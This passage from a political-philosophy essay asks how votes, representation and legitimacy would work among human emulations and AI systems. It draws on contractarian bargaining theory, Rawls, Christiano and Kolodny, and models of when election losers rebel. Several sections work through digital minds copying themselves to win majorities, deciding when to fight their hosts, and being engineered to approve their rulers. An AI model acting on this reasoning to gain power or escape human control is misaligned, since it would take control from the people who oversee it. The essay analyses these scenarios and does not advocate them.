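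Still, some copies do resemble fake accounts. If an em splits into a million copies on Monday, votes on Tuesday and merges on Wednesday, the copies probably existed and could have suffered, but they had no separate lives for a new law to affect. A copy who takes a job, makes friends and stays separate for years has as much reason to want a vote as anyone else. A registrar could therefore ask whether a copy has lived separately and seems likely to continue. This test justifies a waiting period better than the fear of being outvoted does. The period would only need to be long enough to expose temporary copies, which might take much less than seven years. Licences would still be needed to limit the number of permanent copies.

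### Counting those who cannot vote

Legislatures may not be sure whether the members of some class of AI systems are persons. One apparent compromise is to weight their votes by the probability that they are. If officials put that probability at 15%, 30 million systems would have 4.5 million votes against 10 million for the humans. Each system would then have only 15% of the vote it was owed if the systems are in fact persons. If they instead have no inner life, 4.5 million votes from machines would be counted in elections, and two more doublings of their population would give the machines a majority.

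A fraction in a constitution can also conceal who gets the power. The United States Constitution of 1787 allocated seats in the House of Representatives by counting all free persons and three-fifths of "all other Persons", which meant slaves. Slaves couldn't vote, so counting them gave more seats to states whose voters included the slaveholders. Southern delegates had wanted to count slaves in full. People often misread the fraction as a measure of how much the framers thought a slave was worth.

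The census of 1790 found about 455,000 free people in Virginia and 431,000 in Pennsylvania. Congress allowed one seat for every 33,000 people, ignoring remainders, and Virginia received 19 seats to Pennsylvania's 13. Virginia's 293,000 slaves accounted for the difference:

| How the count treats slaves | Virginia's seats |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 13 |
| As three-fifths of a person | 19 |
| As whole persons | 22 |

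By the same arithmetic, Virginia, Maryland, Kentucky, Georgia and the Carolinas together had 47 of the 105 seats, and would have had 33 if the count had left slaves out. The clause affected presidential elections too, because each state's number of electors depends on its number of seats in Congress. Thomas Jefferson won the election of 1800 by 73 electoral votes to 65, and would probably have lost without the clause.

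Ems could produce the same effect even if nobody called them slaves. Suppose two districts have 200,000 human voters each, and one of them also contains a data centre with 800,000 ems who can't vote. If the country allots one seat per 100,000 inhabitants, the district with the data centre gets ten seats and the other gets two. Counting each em as three-fifths of a person would still give the district with the data centre six. As long as ems can't vote, they are better off not being counted at all, because the extra seats give more power to human voters who may profit from keeping ems as they are. A company could also gain its district more seats by copying its ems the day before the census.

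The simplest remedy is to allot seats by the number of people entitled to vote, although this would also take seats from places with many children. The United States tried a narrower remedy after abolition, when former slaves counted in full toward representation and the southern states stood to gain seats even if they kept Black citizens from voting. The Fourteenth Amendment (1868) required a cut in the representation of any state that denied the vote to its adult male citizens. Southern states kept Black men from voting for generations, but Congress never took away any seats as a penalty.

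## Whether legitimate rule requires roughly equal power

Congress could ignore the Fourteenth Amendment's penalty for generations because the Black citizens it would have helped had no means of making Congress enforce it. Most people would say that their weakness explains the injustice but doesn't excuse it. But one tradition in political philosophy holds that the terms of a just order depend partly on what each party could do if there were no such order. If that is right, we can't say what justice requires among ems until we know how strong they are, and the off-switch objection applies to whether an arrangement is just as well as whether it would last.

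According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, contractarians think self-interested people have reason to accept moral rules and a government because others can harm them and because they can gain by cooperating. A rival tradition, contractualism, starts from respect for persons and looks for rules that one could justify to each of them, whatever their strength.

### Too weak to resist

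Hobbes's argument in *Leviathan* (1651) starts from equality, by which he mainly meant that people are vulnerable to one another. One man may be visibly stronger than another, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in strength. He concluded that no one can claim a benefit that others may not claim too.

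Digital minds could upset this rough equality by making some minds too weak to threaten others and some too hard to kill. An em whose only copy sits on its host's server has little chance of killing the host, while a lone attacker smashing hardware could not wipe out a clan with archives in twenty countries. Minds would also be unequal if one had a thousand times as long to think as another.

Later in the book, Hobbes gave a second argument that relies less on strength. Even if nature made people unequal, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so anyone who wants peace must grant them equality. This argument might protect ems scanned from people who would insist on equal terms, unless their host can edit them to accept less.

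Vulnerable people can also end up accepting a terrible contract. Hobbes thought life without government was so bad that people would hand their rights to a sovereign, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a bad enough starting point may lead a contractarian to justify totalitarianism. An em might likewise accept any terms if the alternative were deletion.

David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), argued that justice exists only because it is useful. If everyone had more than enough of everything, nobody would need rules about property. Ems would still need such rules, because processor time would be scarce even if they might have any virtual luxury. Hume then imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain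 us. They could own nothing against our will: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

*Hume on Resentment* observes that Hume describes this relationship in terms that sound social, such as command, obedience and possession, while denying that it is a society. A data centre could give its ems leases and employment contracts, but on Hume's view these would make no difference if the ems could not resist a breach.

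Whether ems would be in the position of Hume's creatures depends partly on whether they can be reset. In the earlier example, a company earned less after abolishing its ems' council because resentful ems work badly. Those ems can make their resentment felt, so Hume's exception does not cover them. But if the company restored every em each morning from an archive made when it was content, the ems' resentment would never affect the company. Hume's reasoning then implies that the company no longer owes the ems justice, but it is hard to believe that erasing people's complaints reduces what they are owed.

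Hume's own examples are also a reason for caution about this exception. He thought animals were plainly too weak to have a claim to justice. He then wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians "tempted us to imagine" the same of them, and that Europeans had thrown off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice. His wording suggests that he thought the colonists were mistaken. People who judge others too weak to have a claim to justice usually stand to gain from that judgment, and they evidently do not always treat the weak gently. If ems became strong enough, the exception could one day apply to humans, who could then appeal only to the ems' kindness.

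### What each side could get alone

Hume's exception covers only creatures who cannot resist at all. In bargaining theory, every difference in strength matters. The standard formula comes from the mathematician John Nash's paper *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Two parties can share a resource of size 1 if they agree. If they do not, each gets its disagreement point, $d_1$ or $d_2$. Nash proved that only one division satisfies a few plausible conditions, such as wasting nothing and treating identically placed parties alike. It is the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains:

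$$\max_x \; (x - d_1)(1 - x - d_2)$$

If both parties value the resource in proportion to its size, the solution is

$$x = d_1 + \frac{1 - d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

Each party gets what it could have secured alone, plus half of whatever the agreement adds.

Suppose a group of humans and a clan of ems can together produce one unit of electricity. Without an agreement, the humans would get 0.1 units and the clan 0.7. The clan then copies itself, and with more members it can run more of the generators without the humans.

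| | Humans | Clan |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement point before copying | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Share under the agreement | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Disagreement point after copying | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Share under the agreement | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The humans have lost 70% of their share, although they need as much electricity as before and have done nothing wrong. The average em may not have gained either. If the clan grew from 1,000 members to 2,000, each member's share fell from 0.0008 to about 0.0005.

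Somebody must also decide who the parties are before the formula can be applied. If each of the original 1,000 ems had to sign separately, while the humans still counted as one party, the formula would divide the 0.2 that agreement adds into 1,001 equal parts, and the humans would get barely more than 0.1. A theory meant to derive justice from the facts of power therefore depends on first solving the boundary problem.

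David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the most developed attempt to derive morality from a bargain of this kind. His rule, minimax relative concession, measures each party's concession as a share of the most it could gain, and makes the largest such share as small as possible. In the example, the humans could get at most 0.3, which is everything the clan could not get alone, and the clan could get at most 0.9. At 0.2 and 0.8 each gives up half of its possible gain, so Gauthier's rule gives the same shares as Nash's. In 2013 he stopped treating morality as a bargain and proposed that rational cooperators would choose the outcome that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible, which also gives 0.2 and 0.8.

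Gauthier's theory protects the weak by restricting where the bargaining starts. The restriction, which he called the Lockean proviso, bars anyone from bargaining with an advantage gained by making others worse off. Suppose 0.3 of the clan's 0.7 would come from generators it seized from the humans. Without the seizure each side would have 0.4, so the bargaining starts there and each side gets 0.5. But if the clan would make its 0.7 with generators it built itself, the proviso changes nothing and the humans still get 0.2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that unequal natural talents could bring dominance back even after the proviso had removed past coercion. The ability to copy oneself is an extreme case of such a talent. An em who makes a thousand copies on hardware she bought has robbed nobody, though she may have raised the price of electricity, and it is unclear whether that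 counts as making others worse off.

Gauthier's argument for the proviso is practical. People tend not to keep a bargain that began in coercion, so even a strong party should want a fair start if it needs the others to comply. This is a good argument among humans, who cannot watch each other all the time. But a host that can read an em's memory and test its copies for disloyalty has much less need of voluntary compliance, so Gauthier's argument gives the host less reason to treat ems fairly as its control over them grows.

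### A contract that follows strength

The economist James Buchanan wanted a theory of constitutions that did not assume equality. In the chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) that Econlib publishes as *Constitutional Contract*, he imagines two people on an island who can grow food, guard it or steal it. Each adjusts his efforts until he cannot do better, given what the other is doing. Buchanan calls the result the natural distribution. Because guarding and stealing produce nothing, both people can gain by agreeing to do less of them. In his account, law begins with this agreement to disarm.

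A rule that each person keeps what he grows has no special standing in Buchanan's theory, because the stronger person may do better by stealing. If the inequality is large enough, the agreement may resemble a contract of slavery, in which the weak work for the strong and in return keep something more than bare subsistence. Buchanan admits that this is a rather tortuous account of slavery, and says he includes it to make the theory fully general. He is trying to explain how rights might arise, and does not claim that such a contract would be fair.

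He comes closer to a theory of legitimacy in the next chapter, Econlib's *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, which asks why people would obey rules they never agreed to. His answer is that they compare their position with what they could expect if everyone renegotiated now. Suppose A would have ten units in anarchy and B two, and disarmament brings them to fifteen and seven. Years later, A comes to believe that in anarchy they would now have six each. B has much less to fear from a breakdown than before, so A may offer to move to thirteen and nine. (If they split the gains from peace equally, as Nash's formula would, they would have eleven each, so A has conceded half of the difference.)

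In a large society, A relies on the state to defend his fifteen units. But Buchanan expects a state to grow reluctant to enforce rights that have come to differ greatly from the underlying distribution of strength. He thinks a government earns legitimacy by keeping to a legal structure in which most people's claims stay within what they could reasonably expect to get by renegotiating.

Under this theory, a drafter can still write down in advance a duty to renegotiate, and leave the shares open. But if the number of ems doubled every month, the parties might have to renegotiate every month.

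Buchanan also thought that people's skills were safer from theft than their land or machines. A thief can take a field, but usually cannot benefit from a violinist's skill unless the violinist plays. Ems lose this protection, because a thief who copies a lawyer's mind also gets the lawyer's skills. But ems may be better than humans at keeping old agreements. Buchanan expected sons to break the law more readily than fathers who had given their word, and in his illustration violations rise tenfold in a generation. An em copied after the agreement remembers giving her word, so Hume's objection that our ancestors' consent does not bind us is weaker for her than for a human born after it.

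### Why strength may be the wrong kind of reason

The contractarian case for making justice depend on power can be put as an argument:

1. A rule of justice binds a party only if that party has a reason to keep it.
2. A party's reasons come from its own interests.
3. Keeping rules towards others serves a party's interests only if they can help it or harm it.
4. So nobody owes justice to those who can do neither.

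(Hume does not fit this exactly, since he appeals to what is useful to society as a whole.) An advantage of this approach is that strong parties might accept the terms. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the parties may not all agree to cooperate if everyone's preferences get equal weight, because those with good alternatives are offered no more than those with none. But they also think weighting people by bargaining power comes dangerously close to "might makes right".

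Rawls denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" was a conception of justice at all, because a conception of justice has to settle people's claims without regard to their ability to intimidate each other. One of his targets was R. B. Braithwaite's book on game theory and moral philosophy (1955), in which a pianist named Luke and a trumpeter named Matthew have adjoining rooms with thin walls. Luke would rather have silence than hear both instruments at once, while Matthew would rather have the noise. Braithwaite's solution lets Matthew play about three evenings in five, because he would lose less if they failed to agree. Rawls thought this was plainly wrong, since tolerating noise doesn't give Matthew a better claim to play.

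In *Theories of Justice* (1989), Brian Barry distinguished justice as mutual advantage, which gives each party what it could bargain for, from justice as impartiality, which requires terms that nobody could reasonably reject. He observed that we normally think justice matters most where power is extremely unequal, although on Hume's theory it stops applying there.

Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) explains why the contract tradition leaves out people with severe disabilities, foreigners and animals. She argues that it treats two questions as one: who designs the principles of justice, and for whom they are designed. A being that cannot take part in the bargaining may still have claims on those who can. An em whose host has paused her during a negotiation is in this position.

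These replies reject the second premise. If people can also act from a wish to live on terms that others could accept, their reasons are not limited to self-interest. Some parties, such as an AI built without a sense of justice, may have no such wish. The weak might then have no argument that would persuade it, but its treatment of them could still be unjust.

Contractarians can answer that their theory excludes fewer beings than critics suppose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractarians think it is rational to include anyone who can both benefit from cooperation and return the benefit. Ems appear to qualify because they can work, but an owner may get that work without including them. In the earlier comparison of tenants and slaves, slavery paid owners about 5% more. Owners would have a reason to free ems only if enslaved ems worked badly enough to cancel that gain.

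Contractarians have also suggested that the weak can gain standing through stronger friends. In Andrew Cohen's version, a third party gains rights because one of the parties to an agreement cares about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a man who refuses to make an agreement unless it protects his dog. A human widow might likewise insist on protection for her husband's emulation, but a generic emulation would have no one to do this for it. Even the husband's emulation would be safe only while she still cared and could still bargain.

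Rawls's theory still depends partly on how power is distributed. In *A Theory of Justice*, he listed rough equality among the circumstances that make justice necessary, meaning that people's abilities are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest. Barry and Nussbaum both objected to this condition, which Rawls took from Hume. Read strictly, Rawls's theory would not apply if a single clan could dominate everyone else.

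Another part of Rawls's theory suits ems much better. He asked what principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, where they did not know their own strength, talents or place in society. Someone drafting a constitution for ems today really does not know how strong each party will be. This ignorance made the off-switch objection seem powerful, but here it helps, because nobody can yet tilt the rules towards whoever will turn out to be strong. This advantage will not last, because once a company knows that it will own the first human-scale data centre, it will favour rules that benefit the owner.

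### Justifying democracy without strength

The critics show that bargaining strength is a poor foundation for justice, but this does not establish that everyone should have a vote. Thomas Christiano, Niko Kolodny and David Estlund have each tried to justify democracy without appealing to what voters could do if they rebelled.

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Christiano starts from the claim that everyone's interests matter equally. People disagree about what equal treatment requires, and they tend to favour arrangements that suit their own interests and backgrounds. If one group ruled according to its own judgement, the others could reasonably see this as treating their interests as less important. Christiano concludes that people need a form of equality they can all see despite their disagreements, and that an equal say in making the law provides it.

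Christiano's argument does not depend on numbers or force, so a drafter could apply it to minds of unknown power. It requires that those minds be able to see that they are being treated as equals. A human might be unable to check that a legislature whose members think a thousand times faster had given her a fair hearing. Christiano also limits the argument to people with roughly equal stakes in the decisions they share. A fast em would experience a government's term as far longer than a human would, so she may have much more at stake. In that case, Christiano's argument would no longer show that their votes should be equal, though it would not follow that the em should rule the human.

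Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that it is bad to be subject to another person's power without having comparable power over him, even if he treats you well. Laws give some people great power over others, but he thinks democracy makes this less objectionable because everyone has the same opportunity to influence the laws.

Kolodny's argument also applies to ems without requiring an estimate of their strength, and an em whose host can halt it is an especially clear case of hierarchy. Giving the em a vote would not be enough, because it would still be subordinate to a host that could pause it without asking anybody. Satisfying Kolodny would also require limits on who controls the hardware. Hobbes and Hume made rough equality of power a condition for having claims of justice, whereas for Kolodny something close to it is what the weaker party can demand, most strongly when the inequality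 is greatest.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund gives more weight to the quality of decisions. He accepts that some people know better than others how to govern, but argues that this does not entitle them to rule. The justification for their power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view, and qualified people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. He argues that democracy has authority because it does better than choosing policies at random and, unlike rule by experts, can be justified in terms acceptable to every qualified point of view.

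A superhuman AI would be a good test of Estlund's objection to rule by experts. It might prove its expertise so thoroughly that no reasonable person could dispute it, at least on technical matters such as running a power grid, and the objection would then be weaker. The objection would still hold for questions such as how much comfort humans should give up so that more ems can run, because people could accept the AI's expertise on the grid and still disagree about that.

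Copying also threatens the claim that democracy does better than chance. Suppose three voters each have a 60% chance of choosing the better of two policies, and judge independently. The majority is right 64.8% of the time. If two of the three are copies who always agree, the majority is right only 60% of the time, and the third voter has no influence. Estlund does not rely on this kind of calculation, which requires more independence than real voters have. But whatever benefit an election gets from combining many voters' judgments, a million copies of one mind would provide little of it.

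None of these three arguments requires knowing in advance how strong anybody will be. They depend instead on whether the minds can recognise fair treatment, what they have at stake, whose power they live under, and whether they judge separately. Some of these facts are also unknown today, but they concern what the minds are like and how they live, so an em would not lose its claim to a vote merely because somebody had moved it to a weaker server.

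### Truces and stability for the right reasons

A constitution can be just and still collapse when one side becomes stronger. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls contrasted two kinds of agreement that might last for different reasons. The weaker kind is a modus vivendi, or truce, which he compared to a treaty that two states keep only because each would lose too much by breaking it. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe sometimes tolerated each other on this basis. Each side believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so toleration would have ended once either was strong enough to win.

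Rawls calls the better kind "stability for the right reasons." Citizens with different religions and philosophies each find grounds in their own beliefs for supporting the same political principles, and they continue to support those principles when their own group becomes more powerful. Rawls tested whether an agreement was more than a truce by asking whether it would survive a change in the distribution of power between the groups.

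The company that obeyed its ems' council only while doing so was profitable had a truce with them. A charter between clans would also be a truce if each clan kept it only because the others were equally strong. A truce between humans may last for decades because the balance of power changes slowly. If a clan can double in size in a month, a truce could end soon after it was made, so ems need stability for the right reasons more than humans do.

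Copying also makes that stability harder to achieve. Suppose 999 ems support the constitution on principle and one does not. One such person would hardly matter in a human society of a thousand. But if the dissenting em and her copies double every month while the others do not copy themselves, there will be 1,024 of them after ten months, a majority. Rawls accepted that some citizens would be unreasonable, as long as they remained too few to undermine the system. Among ems who can copy themselves, unreasonable citizens who are few today may not be few next year.

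Rawls hoped that a truce could develop into something better as people who grew up under fair institutions came to value them for their own sake. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed would have time for this in a month or two, which they would experience as several generations. Humans living beside them would not have time for it that quickly, and might still be keeping the truce for prudential reasons after the ems had held their principles for subjective centuries.

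### Minds built to approve

A developer might try to skip this long process by building minds that support the constitution from the start. Shulman and Bostrom consider a version of this as a way to protect humans once digital minds outnumber them. It would mean creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement and pass this wish on to the minds they design. These minds' endorsement would seem to strengthen the case for the arrangement, but Shulman and Bostrom ask whether there is something wrong with engineering a mind's preferences specifically to obtain its consent.

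*In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), by Bernard Williams, gives a reason to think that legitimate rule requires roughly equal power. Williams argued that a government claiming to rule by more than force has to justify its power to its subjects, and that their acceptance of the justification doesn't count if the coercive power being justified produced it. If a company writes approval of its rule into the ems it hosts, that approval fails Williams's test because it was produced by the company's control over their minds.

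This matters especially for theories that rest legitimacy on agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, such theories are distinctive because the agreement itself provides the justification, without needing an outside truth to support it. If so, a ruler who can create minds that agree to its rule can justify that rule by creating them.

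The counter-argument from the discussion of Emma's vote also applies here. Upbringing shapes people's values, and democratic states pay for many schools. If any outside influence on people's values invalidated their consent, no human's consent would count and no government would be legitimate. Williams's principle therefore cannot rule out every belief that power has helped to produce.

Shulman and Bostrom accept that people would object more to shaping a child's political dispositions by genetic engineering than by education, partly because engineering bypasses the child's mind and will. But they give two reasons why digital minds might differ. There may be no natural default for a new AI, so its programmers have to choose some preferences for it and may as well choose good ones. And an engineered human might have deeper desires that conflict with an implanted one, making her feel guilty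 or frustrated, whereas a digital mind could be more unified.

The first reason does not apply to ems. An emulation of a particular person has an obvious default, which is that person's mind at the time of the scan, so an engineer who makes the emulation more loyal overrules that person. The second reason, which concerns the mind's welfare, seems sound, but it does not make the mind's consent more meaningful. A mind with no inner resistance to its rulers may be happier, but it is also less likely to notice when they have become tyrants.

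A better way to separate upbringing from engineering is to ask whether the approval could have failed. Let $A$ be the event that a mind approves of its government. Approval tells us something about the government only to the extent that

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{the government is just})}{P(A \mid \text{the government is unjust})}$$

is greater than 1. Suppose 90% of people brought up under a just government approve of it, and 30% of people brought up under an unjust one do (the figures are illustrative). The ratio is 3, so their approval is fairly good evidence despite all those school assemblies. If an engineer builds minds that approve in either case, the ratio is 1, and a billion of them add nothing to the evidence. Human upbringing usually leaves the ratio above 1 because parents, friends, churches and enemies pull in different directions, and because children rebel. A state that controlled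 every influence on its children might bring the ratio close to 1 without any engineering, and Williams would presumably discount their approval too.

Williams also suggested asking whether people would keep a belief once they understood how they came to hold it. That works well for humans, who may become angry when they find out. It works badly for a mind whose designers anticipated the question and made it content with the answer. An examiner would learn more by running the mind under a bad government, or showing it convincing evidence of one, and seeing whether it objects. (Doing this to ten thousand copies would raise some ethical problems of its own.)

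A ruler could also get the result it wants without editing anyone, by scanning a thousand people, finding one who sincerely admires it, and copying only her. Each copy has the original's opinions, which she formed in the ordinary way, and would change them if the ruler behaved badly. Each copy's consent is genuine and may well make the ruler's authority over that copy legitimate. But a million copies do not show that a million people considered the matter and agreed, because the ruler chose whom to copy and the other 999 people it scanned might have voted differently.

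None of this makes it wrong to build minds that want to protect humans. If humans are the party with 0.06 of the resource, such minds may be their best protection. Shulman and Bostrom think preserving human property and privileges could be a defensible compromise for reasons that do not depend on engineered consent, such as avoiding conflict and allowing for the chance that one's moral theory is wrong. The engineered minds' support might keep that compromise in force, but its defenders would still have to justify it to minds able to reject it.

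## When the losers of an election accept the result

Even under a fair constitution, no higher authority can make a defeated government leave office, so elections decide who rules only if the losers accept the results.

Human democracy is already fragile, even though nobody can copy its voters, and the losers of elections have often refused to accept the result. In *Democracy*, Adam Przeworski (2024) counts 555 elections and 320 coups that have transferred power since the Second World War. In *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years.

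### Taking turns in office

Przeworski's *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999) explains why losers comply by supposing that a coin toss chooses the government. The winners may take whatever the constitution allows, and must toss the coin again when their term ends. Such a government has no electoral reason to behave well, because its conduct doesn't affect the next toss. The losers may still accept the result. They might gain more today by rebelling, but if their chance of winning later tosses is good enough, they can expect to gain more overall by waiting. The winners may accept the next toss for the same reason.

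How likely the losers must be to win later elections before they will accept defeat depends on what they could expect from a fight. Suppose that a term in office is worth 1 and a term in opposition 0, and that whoever wins a fight rules permanently while the other side gets nothing (these values and the figures that follow are illustrative). Let $p$ be the losers' chance of winning each later election, $q$ their chance of winning a fight, and $c$ the harm they would suffer by fighting, where 1 equals the value of a term in office. Let $d$ measure their patience, so that a term in office one election from now is worth $d$ times as much as a term today.

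If the losers comply, they get nothing this term and can expect $p$ in each later one:

$$dp + d^2p + d^3p + \dots = \frac{dp}{1-d}$$

If they fight, they pay $c$ and have a chance $q$ of holding office forever, which is worth

$$\frac{q}{1-d} - c$$

Complying is at least as good as fighting when

$$q \le dp + (1-d)c$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $c = 1$, a party with a 50% chance of winning later elections complies unless its chance of winning a fight is above 55%. If its chance of winning later elections is only 20%, this limit falls to 28%.

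The winners have a similar choice when their term ends. They hold the next election if their own chances satisfy $q \le p + (1-d)c$, which is a little easier to meet because they don't have to spend a term out of power first.

A company that hosts ems might have supporters who win 30% of elections, while the company would win 90% of fights because it controls the servers. After losing an election it would fight, because its 90% chance of winning is above its limit of 37%. It would accept the result only if a fight did it damage worth at least 6.3 terms of office. Ems who ran the company's power supply might be able to make a fight that damaging, but ems who only lived on its servers probably could not.

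The limit is an average of $p$ and $c$, weighted by patience, so a patient party looks mainly at its chances in later elections and an impatient one mainly at what it would lose by fighting. Subjective speed therefore affects the limit. If a human's $d$ is 0.9 per term and an em running at 1,000 times human speed discounts the future at the same rate per subjective year, the em's $d$ is $0.9^{1000}$, which is practically zero, and its limit is $c$. If the em would lose a full term by fighting, it never rebels, because its chance of winning can't exceed 1. If it would lose a tenth of a term, it rebels whenever its chance of winning is above 10%, while a human party facing the same loss, with an even chance in later elections, would wait until its chance was above 46%.

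So high speed makes a party more compliant when $c$ is greater than $p$, and more rebellious when $c$ is less than $p$. An em with archives in several countries might lose little from a failed coup and so be more rebellious, while one with no archive elsewhere has more to lose. This assumes that ems are as impatient per subjective year as humans, which may be wrong for beings who expect to live for millennia. A drafter could also restore the original $d$ by holding elections every 35 hours, but human voters would have too little time to learn who the candidates were.

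### Votes as a count of fighters

If all citizens are equally strong and equally well armed, the side with more votes would probably win a civil war. The losers can learn this from a vote, though not from a coin toss, without fighting the war. Condorcet wrote in 1785 that people had adopted majority rule for the sake of peace, because authority had to rest with those who had force. Przeworski takes up this idea and calls voting "a reading of chances in the eventual war".

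On LessWrong, a user called Vratko_Polak gave much the same answer to the comment about the off switch. He agreed that political systems are about power, and said that democracy reveals shifts in power without open conflict, because an election shows how many fighters each party would have. The count may be far from a party's real military strength and still deter the weaker side from fighting. Human democracies already use an imprecise count, with every adult as one and every adolescent as zero. He thought more elaborate voting weights might even do harm, since parties would then compete to increase their weight, which could become as damaging as a war.

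A formula in Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, shows how rough the count may be. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, lets a fight destroy a fraction $\alpha$ of everything there is to win, and considers two parties deciding whether to hold elections at all. If one party has a chance $p$ at the polls and $q$ in a fight, both parties prefer elections when

$$(1-\alpha)q \;\le\; p \;\le\; (1-\alpha)q + \alpha$$

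The range of election chances that both sides would accept rather than fight is exactly $\alpha$ wide, where $\alpha$ is the share of wealth a war would destroy. If a war would destroy a fifth of the country's wealth and the two sides are evenly matched, either side's chance at the polls can be anywhere from 40% to 60%. So Vratko_Polak is right that the count need not be exact, but the allowable error depends on how destructive a war would be. Ems who could capture a data centre undamaged would need elections that tracked each side's strength quite closely.

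Vratko_Polak saw no special problem in copying, because an election measures how strong a party is, however it became strong. This is true only if copies add as much to a party's strength in a fight as they do to its vote. Suppose two equal sides compete, one wins, and it then copies its members. With $d = 0.9$ and $c = 1$ as before:

| What the winners do | Losers' chance in later elections | Losers' chance in a fight | Limit | What the losers do |
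|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make no copies | 50% | 50% | 55% | Comply |
| Make copies that vote but can't fight | 20% | 50% | 28% | Fight |
| Make copies that vote and fight | 20% | 20% | 28% | Comply |

A copy that controls no machinery and runs on a rented server adds a vote to its side but very little military strength. Przeworski concedes that votes stop predicting who would win a war once fighting becomes professional and technical, since a general with ten thousand drones has only one vote. He thinks elections still show who would rebel and over what.

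Even if every copy could fight, copying would increase a clan's strength gradually but could give it complete control of parliament all at once. Take the three clans with 45, 35 and 20 members, and suppose a side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the fighters. The largest clan's 56th member gives it a majority, so it wins every later election. For the other two clans, $p$ is then zero and the limit is 10%. But together they still have 55 of the 111 fighters, and so a nearly even chance of winning a fight. Rebelling would remain their better option until the largest clan had 495 members and their chance had fallen to 10%. At one doubling a month, the largest clan would take a little over three months to grow from 56 to 495.

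### Balanced and lopsided countries

Many political scientists have thought democracy safest when every large group has a real chance of winning elections. *When is Democracy an Equilibrium?* (Chacón, Robinson and Torvik, 2011) argues that this view leaves out a group's chance of winning a war, which increases with the group's size just as its chance of winning an election does.

Guyana and Mauritius are former British colonies, each divided between people of East Indian descent and everyone else. When Guyana became independent in 1966, the two groups were about equal in size, so either could hope to win elections. When Mauritius became independent in 1968, East Indians were about 70% of the population, and the others had little hope of winning if people voted by ethnicity. Mauritius stayed democratic, while Forbes Burnham made himself dictator of a one-party state in Guyana, which on the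 usual view should have become the stable democracy.

In one model, two parties can either compete for votes or fight. A small party does better in elections than its natural support would suggest, because it can promise voters a lot and will seldom have to keep its promises. It does worse in a fight, because people join the side that looks likely to win for fear of being punished for backing the loser. The small party may therefore prefer losing elections to fighting. When the parties are equal, each has a good chance of winning a fight, and fighting may be more attractive to both. If war is destructive enough, both parties prefer democracy whatever their sizes.

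Chacón and colleagues then looked at Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought a civil conflict known as La Violencia from the mid-1940s to the early 1960s, killing between 100,000 and 200,000 people. From 1946 to 1950, fighting was more intense in municipalities where the two parties had more equal support. This fits the model, but those municipalities may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the pattern may not hold for whole countries. Przeworski himself found, by contrast, that democracies are more likely to fall when one party has over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. The two findings may be compatible, since a party with that many seats can dismantle democracy without a rebellion.

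If this is right, a dominant clan of ems might hold elections safely for centuries, because it would always win them and nobody could expect to defeat it in a war. This arrangement would be self-enforcing, but smaller clans would have little reason to value it apart from peace.

### Knowing when to rebel

Fearon doesn't think any of this explains why people hold elections. If the parties know how strong they are, they could divide the spoils in proportion to their strength and let one of them run the government. If they insist on taking turns, they could toss a coin weighted by their military odds, which would be cheaper than an election and more accurate. Przeworski answers that nobody can write a contract covering everything a government may have to decide. A party with permanent control over the remaining decisions could use them to weaken everyone else, so control has to alternate. Fearon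 replies that elections would still be a bizarrely elaborate way to randomise.

His own explanation starts from a problem Weingast described in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). A ruler can't survive if enough citizens resist together, but anyone who resists alone is likely to end up in prison. A ruler can exploit this by wronging one group while keeping the other content. The ruler stays within limits only if each group will resist a wrong done to the other, which requires them to agree on what counts as a wrong. A constitution can help by marking the limits in advance. Hadfield and Weingast extend this to law in general in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014). They argue that ordinary people can punish wrongdoers without a central authority, but only if they share a standard for what deserves punishment.

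In Fearon's model, a ruler divides a fixed sum among the citizens each year and keeps what remains. A citizen can protest at some loss to herself, and if enough citizens protest in the same year, the ruler falls. When everyone can see the whole division, the citizens can agree to rebel if the ruler takes too much, which gives the ruler a reason to be generous. But if each citizen sees only her own share and small protests go unnoticed, a citizen who gets nothing can't tell whether others have been cheated too, so no one protests and the ruler always keeps everything.

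Elections solve the problem by giving everyone the same information at the same time. If the ruler cancels the vote or openly falsifies it, all citizens know that this is the moment to rebel. The result also combines what each citizen knows about her own share, so a ruler who has cheated many people loses. In Fearon's model, citizens therefore get as much as they could if everyone saw the whole division. *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta 2013) treats elections purely as a public signal of the ruler's popularity, and also finds that this signal can lead a losing ruler to step down.

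Fearon thinks subtle fraud is the weak point. A ruler can buy one television station, prosecute one opponent and pad the vote in a few districts without any single step being blatant enough for everyone to treat it as the signal to protest. Independent observers can help. Fearon reports that in Armenia's 2003 presidential election, observers visited polling stations more or less at random, and the incumbent received almost 6% less on average at those stations in the first round.

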